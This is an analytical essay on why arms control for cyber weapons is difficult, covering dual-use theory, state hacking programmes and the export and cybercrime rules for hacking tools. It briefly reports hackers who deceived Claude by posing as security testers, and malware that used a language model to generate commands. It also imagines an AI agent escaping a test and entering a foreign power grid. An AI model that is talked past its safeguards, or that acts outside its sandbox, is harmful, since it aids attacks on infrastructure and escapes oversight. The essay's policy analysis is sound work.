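Washington and Moscow signed arms agreements during the Cold War despite their distrust, so distrust alone can't explain the lack of a treaty on cyber weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. They point out that every modern arms agreement has limited something with civilian uses, so they replace the question of whether a technology is dual-use with two narrower ones.

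They call the first variable distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by whether the military version looks different, whether it is produced differently, whether armies deploy it differently, and how long it takes to turn a civilian version into a weapon. Battleships are easy to distinguish because they have large guns and heavy armour that cargo ships lack. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, states need better intelligence or closer inspections to detect cheating.

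The second variable, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are the most integrated. Inspecting an integrated technology can reveal secrets unrelated to the inspection. Nuclear plants are separate from most other activity, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory could expose weak points in other military drones and the trade secrets behind commercial ones.

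The two problems are worst in combination. A state that worries about an indistinguishable technology wants to send in inspectors, but if the technology is also widespread, no state can safely let them in. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed character over time, so the data set has 29 episodes.

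| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970, early spacecraft. Agreements in both episodes | Nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, among others. Agreements in three of six episodes |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft, artillery and others. Agreements in all 16 episodes, three of them imposed on defeated powers | Cyber, modern drones, later spacecraft, motor vehicles, modern biology. An agreement in one of five episodes |

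Rockets and satellites provide the best evidence because the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated over both. In 1964 they failed to agree to freeze ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

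Satellites moved in the opposite direction once spacecraft could dock with them, because a craft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A 1984 US government report gave both of the theory's reasons: officials couldn't verify a full ban without the other side's cooperation, and inspections might disclose information that put American security at risk. In June 1979, while the first round was making little progress, the same governments signed SALT II, a treaty limiting missiles, so general hostility can't easily explain why only one of the negotiations succeeded.

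Vaynman and Volpe have good reason to put cyber weapons in the dead zone. A satellite can't photograph an exploit. A tester and an attacker may write one on identical laptops, and turning a test into an attack can be as quick as typing a different address. Modern states also use computer networks for nearly everything they do, so an inspector searching those networks for hidden weapons could also see army payrolls and hospital records.

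Only five of the 29 episodes fall in the dead zone, so the statistical support is weaker than the total might suggest. Four of those five are failures, but the data set records no attempt at an agreement for one of them, the motor vehicle. Cyber is one of the other three, where agreement was attempted, so it can't independently confirm a theory that is supposed to explain it. In the theory's favour, Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, although including them would have added many more apparent successes. They also hold other causes constant and don't claim that technology decides everything. The theory explains well why cyber arms control is difficult, but it can't show that such control is impossible.

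### Biology as an awkward case

Supporters of a cyber ban can point out that governments banned biological weapons even though biology is also dual-use. The two variables partly explain the difference. Vaccine makers and weapons makers may work with the same microbes, but only specialised military units have handled the weapons. An inspector at a vaccine plant might steal a valuable recipe but would learn little about the host country's air defences, while an inspector with access to its military networks might learn how to disable those defences.

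The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is still a problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe place biology in the dead zone from 1953, after which molecular biology transformed the field, and the convention is the only agreement in that zone. They argue that it nevertheless supports their theory because it has no working verification system. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, confirm that monitoring has been inadequate and that an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

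That defence narrows the theory's prediction. If a treaty without inspections counts in the theory's favour, the theory predicts only that states in the dead zone will fail to verify a ban, not that they will fail to write one.

Vaynman and Volpe score chemistry the same as modern biology, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, little use by armed forces and wide use by civilians. Yet they place only chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect, on the ground that chemical weapons had a niche military role. They describe biological weapons as having a niche role too, so the known outcomes seem to have influenced how they classified the two cases. This problem doesn't affect their classification of cyber, which they score as widespread in both military and civilian life.

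The Biological Weapons Convention therefore suggests that governments could ban cyber weapons outright without inspectors. But the Soviet Union joined that convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, so governments signing a similar cyber treaty would have to believe that the ban was worth having even if a rival cheated. They might believe this about germs, which can spread back to the country that released them, but it would be harder to believe about a tool that intelligence services use every day.

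### Counting, inspecting and punishing

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), two researchers at the US Army's cyber institute, had earlier reached a similar conclusion on more practical grounds in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations. They argue that cyber weapons are harder to count than warheads because a state can copy or rewrite them without limit. Many also work only against a particular system, so ten of them may be worth less than one. They think the skill of a country's hackers might be easier to assess, but they doubt that a treaty could limit it, especially when so many skilled people work for private firms.

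Counting weapons matters most for treaties that set ceilings, like the Cold War limits on missiles. A complete ban avoids part of this problem because nobody has to agree whether one exploit equals another. But a ban needs a definition of a cyber weapon, and Reinhold and Reuter find that the available definitions can be applied only after an attack, which is too late for arms control meant to prevent it. Some analysts, for instance, would identify a cyber weapon by its target, its purpose and the damage its user intended. Reinhold and Reuter favour an alternative from their own earlier work, which would assess measurable features of the software. If that worked, an inspector could classify code before anyone used it, but the classification would not be based on its owner's purpose.

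Borghard and Lonergan argue that because people can write malicious software almost anywhere, inspectors verifying a ban would need access to all of a government's networks. They would learn where those networks were weak, which is what an attacker wants to know. The alternative is to spy from outside, as satellites did for nuclear treaties. But a satellite only takes pictures, while a cyber spy has to break in, and the country that catches one can't tell whether the intruder is monitoring a treaty or starting an attack.

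Not all of these difficulties apply to AI. A regulator could test a commercial model by asking it to write exploits, as a customer would, without searching any army's computers. A rule that covered only models on public sale would avoid the worst of the inspection problem, but extending it to models inside intelligence agencies would bring the whole problem back. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because the signs of its purpose are in code that states won't show to rivals.

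Even if states could verify compliance with a ban, they would need a way to penalise violations. A victim would have to identify the attacker and then persuade the other parties to the treaty, many of which couldn't examine the evidence, and this could take months. In July 2026 the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over alleged cyberattacks, Kommersant reports. Russia's delegate at the UN called such accusations fabricated and said the accusers had shown no proof. The sanctions show that governments can attribute attacks confidently enough to act, but a treaty body in which Russia had a vote would be unlikely to have reached a verdict. The biological convention has a similar weakness, which is another reason not to assume that weak enforcement rules out a ban.

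### Banning conduct instead of objects

The case for optimism rests on how nuclear arms control began. In *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, written for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Dahinden (2022) recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons if every other country renounced them and accepted strict inspections. The Soviet Union refused. Progress came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in small steps. In 1963 the superpowers set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They banned nuclear weapons in space in 1967, and the non-proliferation treaty followed in 1968.

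Dahinden, a former Swiss ambassador to the United States, concludes that states should start with limited agreements they could accept now rather than a complete ban on cyber weapons. UN members took one such step before the Global Mechanism began work, when they set up a voluntary directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which resembles the 1963 hotline. Reinhold and Reuter agree that arms control usually moves from minimal rules to stricter ones, though they list treaties that later collapsed or stalled.

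One weakness in the comparison is that several of the early nuclear steps concerned things outsiders could observe, such as an explosion in the atmosphere. Cyber negotiators have few such events to work with, since a successful intrusion may stay hidden for years. The damage is the most visible cyber event, so reformers tend to propose rules about attacks rather than tools.

Dahinden mainly proposes banning the first use of cyber weapons. States could keep their hackers and strike back if attacked. His model is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. He thinks fear of retaliation did at least as much as the law to keep chemical weapons off the European battlefields of the Second World War. He also suggests that states name targets that nobody may attack, such as the systems that control nuclear weapons, because an intrusion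 there could start a war by mistake.

Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. States would then need only to observe what an attack did, without searching a laboratory or deciding whether a program is a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states could respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for an attack that stops trains for an afternoon, but much less so for one that disables a nuclear warning system.

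A rule about conduct could draw a fairly bright line, since "do not switch off a hospital" is easier to apply than "do not possess malicious code". Dahinden admits that states would need hard negotiations to decide what counts as first use, and he doesn't want each government to judge for itself. Spying makes this especially difficult, because states would have to decide whether foreign code found in a power grid counts as first use if it has copied files but damaged nothing.

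A ban on the first use of cyber weapons would do less to support AI red lines than the chemical weapons convention does. That convention also forbids help with making the weapons, so an AI developer can refuse at the first request. Under a first-use ban, possession and research would stay lawful. A model that helped an army write an exploit would be helping with a permitted activity unless the army struck first with it, which the developer couldn't know in advance. Negotiators could add a clause against knowingly helping a forbidden attack. That clause would apply to a firm that joined in an operation, but rarely to one whose model answered a stranger's question about a flaw in a server.

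Dahinden considers the main players' unwillingness to constrain themselves the "paramount problem", ahead of definitions or verification. The biological convention supports his view, since governments that wanted a ban badly enough signed one they couldn't verify. Russia's support for a binding treaty doesn't necessarily count against him, because a state can safely demand a treaty that it expects its rivals to reject. At the July meeting, Russia accused NATO's members of building up offensive capabilities, China made a similar charge against the United States, and EU members accused Russia of malicious operations against them.

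## The offensive cyber programmes of the major powers

The governments that traded hacking accusations at the UN in July 2026 run their own hacking organisations. A flat ban on AI help with cyberattacks would bar them from using AI in that work. Three cases show what they would give up, from a completed act of sabotage to a plan for finding targets.

### Stuxnet

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) on a customer's machines in Iran. Engineers at the security firm Symantec spent months analysing the code. The worm, later named Stuxnet, used four zero-days, at a time when most malicious programs used none. On almost every computer it reached, it only spread. Its payload ran only where Siemens industrial controllers were driving a particular arrangement of motors, which matched the centrifuges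 at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. There it changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet's code suggested a well-funded team with detailed knowledge of Natanz but didn't identify a country. The main evidence of who built it came from officials speaking to the press. In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times, citing unnamed American, European and Israeli officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm in a programme that George W. Bush started and Barack Obama accelerated. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had admitted in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems in a limited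 number of centrifuges, and Iranian officials blamed the same two countries.

Sanger's sources said that one aim of Stuxnet was to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb the plant. Suppose a model able to find the zero-days Stuxnet used had existed in 2008. A flat ban would have forbidden its developer to help, and the result might have been an air strike with many deaths. This doesn't show that Stuxnet was lawful, and the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyber warfare for a NATO-accredited centre, classed it as a use of force. But comparing sabotage with bombing requires the case-by-case judgement that a bright line is supposed to make unnecessary.

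### Volt Typhoon

Some operations gain hidden access to a system in peacetime, without damaging it, so that it could be disrupted later. This is called pre-positioning. In the best-known example, which Microsoft described in May 2023, a group it calls Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure, including targets in Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. The hackers logged in with stolen passwords and mostly used the administrators' own tools rather than malicious programs, so that their activity looked like routine maintenance.

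In February 2024 the main US cyber agencies and the FBI, joined by agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, attributed the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. They had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They inferred this partly from the targets, since a water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort, and the hackers had looked for routes into the equipment that controls physical processes. The agencies published technical traces of the intrusions but little of the intelligence connecting the group to Beijing, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution.

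China's foreign ministry called the first accusations disinformation, and a Chinese state cybersecurity centre later claimed that US agencies had invented the story. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva. Most of the American delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning over US support for Taiwan. This is the American interpretation of ambiguous remarks, though it fits the choice of targets.

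A ban on attacks that cause major damage would not have applied to the Volt Typhoon intrusions, which caused no outages. Extending the ban to all hidden access would also cover most electronic espionage, which every large intelligence service practises. Banning only access meant for sabotage would require evidence of intent, which the victim seldom has.

### The reports on AI mapping of Chinese power networks

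Early in 2026 the Financial Times reported that the US defence department wanted AI tools to identify infrastructure targets in China. OODA Loop's summary, *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, says the department was in talks with leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of the power grids, utilities and sensitive networks of China and other adversaries. UNN's *Pentagon initiates creation of AI tools for automated cyberattacks* adds that the tools would let American forces paralyse an adversary's systems in a conflict.

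The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two cases. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people with knowledge of the plans, who described negotiations. Their account doesn't establish that any company agreed, or that a model ever scanned a Chinese network.

Beijing treated the reports as credible. On 2 March, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had conveyed "solemn concerns" to Washington through several channels (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). She also said that the United States had attacked Chinese critical infrastructure and pre-positioned itself there even before it had AI. Washington makes almost the same accusation against China over Volt Typhoon, and neither government has offered to stay out of the other's power grid.

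Reconnaissance is harder to prohibit than pre-positioning because it comes earlier. A utility can search its own grid for weak points with the same tool a foreign army would use. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, an article on how states use AI for hacking, describes reconnaissance and espionage as a grey area that governments don't count as offensive until it crosses some threshold, such as interfering with critical infrastructure. AI is likely to be most useful at this stage, because an automated system could examine thousands of substations when a human team has to choose a few, and could repeat the work whenever the software changed.

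### What governments publish about their own hacking

The United States is the most open about its intentions. In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, set out a doctrine called persistent engagement, which makes breaking into foreign computers a daily routine in peacetime. Its forces are to stay in constant contact with adversaries in foreign networks and disrupt their operations early, without waiting for an attack on American systems. The defence department's strategy that year committed it to "defend forward", including against hostile activity below the level of armed conflict.

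The White House renewed the commitment in March 2026 in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. The strategy promises to use the government's full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations, give private companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, and rapidly adopt AI agents for both network defence and "disruption". Two months earlier, after US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Trump had seemed to hint with pride at a cyberattack, which a president would be unlikely to do with a chemical attack. He said that "a certain expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas. He didn't say what the expertise was, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed Cyber Command among the forces that had cleared the way.

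Britain's National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, published its principles in 2023. It carries out daily operations against terrorists, criminals and hostile states, and commits to keeping them accountable, precise and calibrated. Much of its work aims to make adversaries distrust their own information and equipment. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £1 billion digital targeting network that would let commanders disable a target with a fighter jet, a drone or an offensive cyber operation. The ministry has said much less in public about whether AI will write the exploits.

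China officially opposes cyberattacks and an arms race in cyberspace, but its 2017 strategy for international cooperation on cyberspace called for faster development of a cyber force. In 2024 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) created a separate Cyberspace Force, which the defence ministry described as a means of defending the country's network borders. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for cyber, surveillance, targeting and other fields. The requests show what officers hoped to buy, which may differ from what they received, and some of the cyber requests may be for defence.

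The evidence of Chinese hackers using AI is more direct. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that China-linked groups used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025. It calls this the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Anthropic found that the hackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

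Russia has sought a binding treaty longer than any other major power, and its 2016 information security doctrine lists preventing conflicts caused by information technology among its aims. In 2020 the US justice department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine and NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. Russia denied the charges. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, Ukraine's computer emergency team found a malicious program called LameHug in July 2025 that used a language model to turn written descriptions into commands on an infected computer. The article links the program to the Russian group APT28.

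Washington and London openly claim a right to hack within limits, while Beijing and Moscow maintain cyber forces but deny the particular attacks they are accused of. The denials may mean that they accept hacking is shameful, and a supporter of a ban could point out that states accused of using chemical weapons deny it too. But intelligence services also conceal lawful work, mainly to protect their methods. What governments admit to possessing is a better test. All four governments maintain official cyber forces, whereas no major power maintains an official branch for offensive chemical warfare, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare and destroy their stocks.

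### Binding states or exempting them

The drafters of a flat ban on AI help with cyberattacks would have to decide whether it applies to these forces. If it does, the United States could not use AI agents for "disruption", China could not use them to look for openings in Guam's networks, and Britain would have to check each of its daily operations for AI help. All three would also have to trust that the others had stopped using AI in their attacks.

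Countries without hackers of their own might sign a ban anyway, but most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

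American officials have a similar reason for refusing, since they are negotiating from a lead in AI and are unlikely to offer to stop using it. In May 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep that lead. He also doubted that the United States and China would be discussing the subject if China were ahead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

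The obvious way to get governments to sign a ban is to exempt them from it. The ban might then let AI developers help only government agencies acting under their own national law to break into computers. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also exempts some states, but no event as clear as a nuclear test identifies which states have cyber forces, and more states regularly acquire them. The exemption would therefore probably have to cover every government.

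An exemption for governments would also have to cover contractors. In 2024, leaked files from i-Soon, a private company in China, showed that it hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. If the exemption included such firms, criminals could claim to be contractors. If it excluded them, governments would hire the same people directly. The AI developer couldn't check, because an intelligence agency won't confirm to a foreign company that a suspicious customer works for it.

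In practice each developer would serve its own government. The Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026). The money was for AI in general and doesn't show that any of the firms writes exploits for the military. But in February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude. He refused to permit only mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so state hacking was not a red line even for a company willing to defy the Pentagon on principle.

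The US government can also decide who else gets a model. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive, in force when they wrote in July 2026, that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, so it effectively disabled the models for every customer. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model to find flaws in its network could suddenly lose access, while an exemption for states would still let American military hackers use the same model.

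A cyber ban that exempted states would be hard to present as a moral rule. A company asked by its own defence ministry to make sarin shells can refuse and cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which its government signed. An engineer who objected to mapping a foreign power grid could not cite the cyber ban in the same way, because the exemption would expressly allow the work. An engineer in Shanghai would read the same exemption as permission to help the PLA.

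Defenders of an exemption can answer that most laws against violence have one too. A country forbids private citizens to bomb buildings while its air force trains to do it, and few people think this makes the law a sham. This reply shows that a rule with an exemption could still be worth having. It could oblige every developer to refuse ransomware gangs and terrorists, including gangs that a government tolerates because they only rob foreigners. But it would be harder to apply than the weapons conventions, which are simple because the identity of the person asking for the weapon makes no difference.

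### Weapons that states gave up

The best objection to this pessimism is that states have banned weapons they already owned and had spent heavily on. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States had a working programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed three years later. Washington and Moscow held the world's largest chemical arsenals and agreed to destroy them. In 1987 they also agreed to scrap a class of nuclear missiles.

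The circumstances were favourable, however. Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield, and nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The missile treaty removed one class of weapon from two countries that kept thousands of nuclear warheads. Governments have no comparable substitute for hacking. They use it to read diplomatic messages and track terrorists, and a state that wanted to slow a centrifuge plant without hacking might have to send saboteurs or aircraft.

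A closer precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye then reported far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, although it dated the start of the decline to 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The episode shows that rival powers can agree to limit hacking for a particular purpose, at least for a while. The agreement did not cover political espionage, military espionage or sabotage.

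Governments have more reason to cooperate against attackers who work for no state. A gang that encrypts hospital records harms Chinese patients as much as American ones, and neither government wants an anonymous group to freeze its country's banks. The protocol Bessent proposed in May 2026 aimed to keep the strongest models from such groups. This kind of cooperation has some precedent. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, after an American request. The invasion of Ukraine ended that cooperation within weeks, which shows that other disputes can override a shared interest in stopping criminals.

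### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China tried to build on this shared interest in September 2026. Before the talks, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to an anonymous source in The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). After a 12-hour session with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said that the next step would be shared protocols for critical threats. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* lists these threats as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons among non-state actors, but does not include hacking by the two governments themselves.

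At the summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident or mentions cyber operations.

The AI incident channel planned by the US and China would probably cover accidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. He said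 both governments would first have to require their companies to report such events, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks using AI among the possible incidents, but these were experts' expectations and not agreed terms.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power network, Chinese officials might mistake it for the start of a war, and a prompt call could persuade them otherwise. They would be less likely to believe the call if they knew American forces were deliberately mapping the same network. A duty to report accidents also doesn't forbid attacks, just as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't ban missiles.

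In November, "incident" was still undefined. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, Chan called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

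Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, by Bessent's account, the two leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that a human must be involved before any such operation begins. In Peru in 2024, the two countries had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons. If the new agreement covers cyber operations at all, it leaves most of them unrestricted. An officer who studied an AI-made map of a power grid and then ordered the attack would comply, as would one who approved a plan like Volt Typhoon. Reconnaissance may not even count as a major military action.

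On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but contains nothing on cyber operations or AI. The next day, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their technological lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

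## Two legal controls on hacking tools: the Wassenaar Arrangement and the cybercrime conventions

Although the major powers keep their own hackers, they have agreed on some rules for the hacking tools that private parties make and sell. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, covers tools that fit a written definition. The Budapest Convention and the UN Convention against Cybercrime rely mainly on the supplier's intent. Anyone drafting a ban on AI help with cyberattacks would probably start from one of these two methods.

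### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that coordinate their controls on exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods. They agree on lists of items by consensus, and each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides which sales to license. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, members cannot compel each other to comply. The group includes Russia but not China or Israel, although Israel automatically adopts the same controls.

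Exporters need a licence to export a listed item, but the government may grant one, so listing isn't a ban. *Arms Control 2.0* (Mulbry, 2021) gives the example of BAE Systems, a British arms company that sold surveillance technology to Saudi Arabia and maintained that the sales complied with Danish export law.

Around 2010, reports emerged that repressive governments were using European products to spy on journalists and activists. In response, France and Britain proposed new entries for the Wassenaar list, and in 2013 the members added one on "intrusion software". The definition required software to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it ran instructions from outside. Spyware on a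 journalist's phone fits this definition, but so does almost any useful exploit, because exploits are written to get past protections and run new instructions.

The drafters controlled the products that generate, install or direct intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control intrusion software itself. If they had, a journalist could have broken export law by crossing a border with an infected phone.

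Security researchers objected to both parts. A researcher who finds a flaw normally sends the software's maker a report on how an attacker could use it, and that report also contains knowledge for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' defences use products that generate and deliver exploits, much as a spyware firm's products do.

### The US draft rule and the exemptions of 2017

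The EU adopted the new entry word for word in October 2014. The US Commerce Department published its own draft in May 2015 and indicated that it might also use the control to regulate the trade in zero-days. Mulbry counts more than 264 comments on the draft, from trade associations, companies and members of Congress. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute warned of a "chilling effect" on research. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

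Delay was a large part of the problem. Even if officials approved every application, attackers could exploit a flaw while the researcher waited for permission to describe it to the people who could fix it. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, at which researchers demonstrate new flaws, because it was difficult to get export licences in time.

European companies had worked under the same definition for months without comparable protest, which suggests that the definition was not disastrous in itself. The licensing rules may explain the difference. EU exporters already had a general licence for most dual-use exports to the United States, Japan and a few other allies, whereas the American draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada.

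The US government dropped the draft and renegotiated with the other members. In 2017 the members exempted the sharing of technical knowledge for two purposes. One was vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The other was cyber incident response, which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the wording that covered testing products, but gave those products no general exemption. The United States issued rules based on the new text only in late 2021.

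### One exploit and two recipients

Suppose a researcher in Paris finds a flaw in a messaging app. She writes a proof of concept, a short exploit that proves the flaw is real by opening the calculator on a test phone, and ten pages explaining how it gets past the phone's protections. She emails both files to the app's maker in Brazil. A former colleague emails the same files to a spyware firm in the United Arab Emirates, which wants to read the messages of its clients' targets.

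Read literally, the 2013 text made the ten pages controlled knowledge in both emails, so both senders needed a licence. The researcher could have avoided needing one by posting the files on a public website, since the Wassenaar controls do not cover published information. But criminals could then have used the flaw before the maker had a fix.

Under the 2017 text, her email is exempt because she is writing to get the flaw fixed and the maker is responsible for fixing it. Her colleague still needs a licence. An inspector would have to know who received the files and why to tell the lawful export from the unlawful one, because the files alone would not show the difference. This makes the control similar to the purpose test in the chemical weapons treaty.

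It gets harder if the recipient is a broker who buys flaws, reports some of them to the makers and sells the rest to governments. The researcher may honestly believe that her report will lead to a fix, and an export official would have to investigate the broker's business to find out whether it will.

People who favour defining the tool can reply that the problem with the 2013 text was its drafting. Stimson Center attributes part of the controversy to governments' failure to consult technical experts, and the members fixed the text within four years. Mulbry wants them to list specific types of software as well, so that exporters in different countries know what the rule covers. Such a list would help, but programmers can rewrite code so that it no longer fits an entry, and the members can update the list only by consensus. The US government says Russia has blocked proposals on other technologies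 since 2022. The 2017 fix also worked by adding tests of purpose and recipient, because no description of the software would have separated the two emails.

### The articles on misuse of devices

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001. Article 6, on "misuse of devices", requires members to punish people who supply tools for hacking. The UN General Assembly adopted its own convention in December 2024, and its Article 11 closely follows Article 6. The full text of the UN convention is in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

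The UN convention first sets out four basic offences: breaking into a computer system, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, and seriously hindering a system. Article 11 then covers people who obtain, make, sell, distribute or possess the means to commit them. To convict someone over a hacking program, a prosecutor has to prove that the program was "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" one of the four offences, and that the accused intended that it "be used for the purpose of committing any of the offences". For a stolen password, the prosecutor has to prove only that the password could open a system and that the accused had the same intent.

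The article excludes tools that a person holds for lawful reasons, "such as for the authorized testing or protection" of a system. An employer's permission therefore protects a tester who keeps many exploits on her laptop.

The word "primarily" was a compromise. The Budapest drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could almost never have proved that a program had no other purpose. They also considered covering any program that a criminal might use, but that would have included ordinary security products. The compromise still worried people who handle such products. In 2007 Germany passed a law based on the article, and several of these people, including the head of a security company, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court rejected the complaints in 2009, ruling that the law did not apply to dual-use programs that people held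 without criminal intent.

An American case shows how prosecutors establish intent without having to show that a tool is itself a weapon. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. Company technicians use such programs every day, but Huddleston had advertised his on a forum popular with hackers. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended some customers to use NanoCore maliciously.

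### What "without right" leaves out

The offences in both conventions apply only to people who act "without right". In its explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe says this phrase exempts acts under lawful government authority, such as those to protect national security. The UN drafters used the same words, and governments will probably read them the same way. States could therefore agree to outlaw hacking without giving up their own cyber forces.

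| | Files sent to the app's maker | Files sent to a spyware firm | Files posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar text of 2013 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Wassenaar text of 2017 | Exempt | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Cybercrime conventions | Lawful | An offence if the program is primarily for crime and the sender intends a crime | The same test as for the spyware firm |

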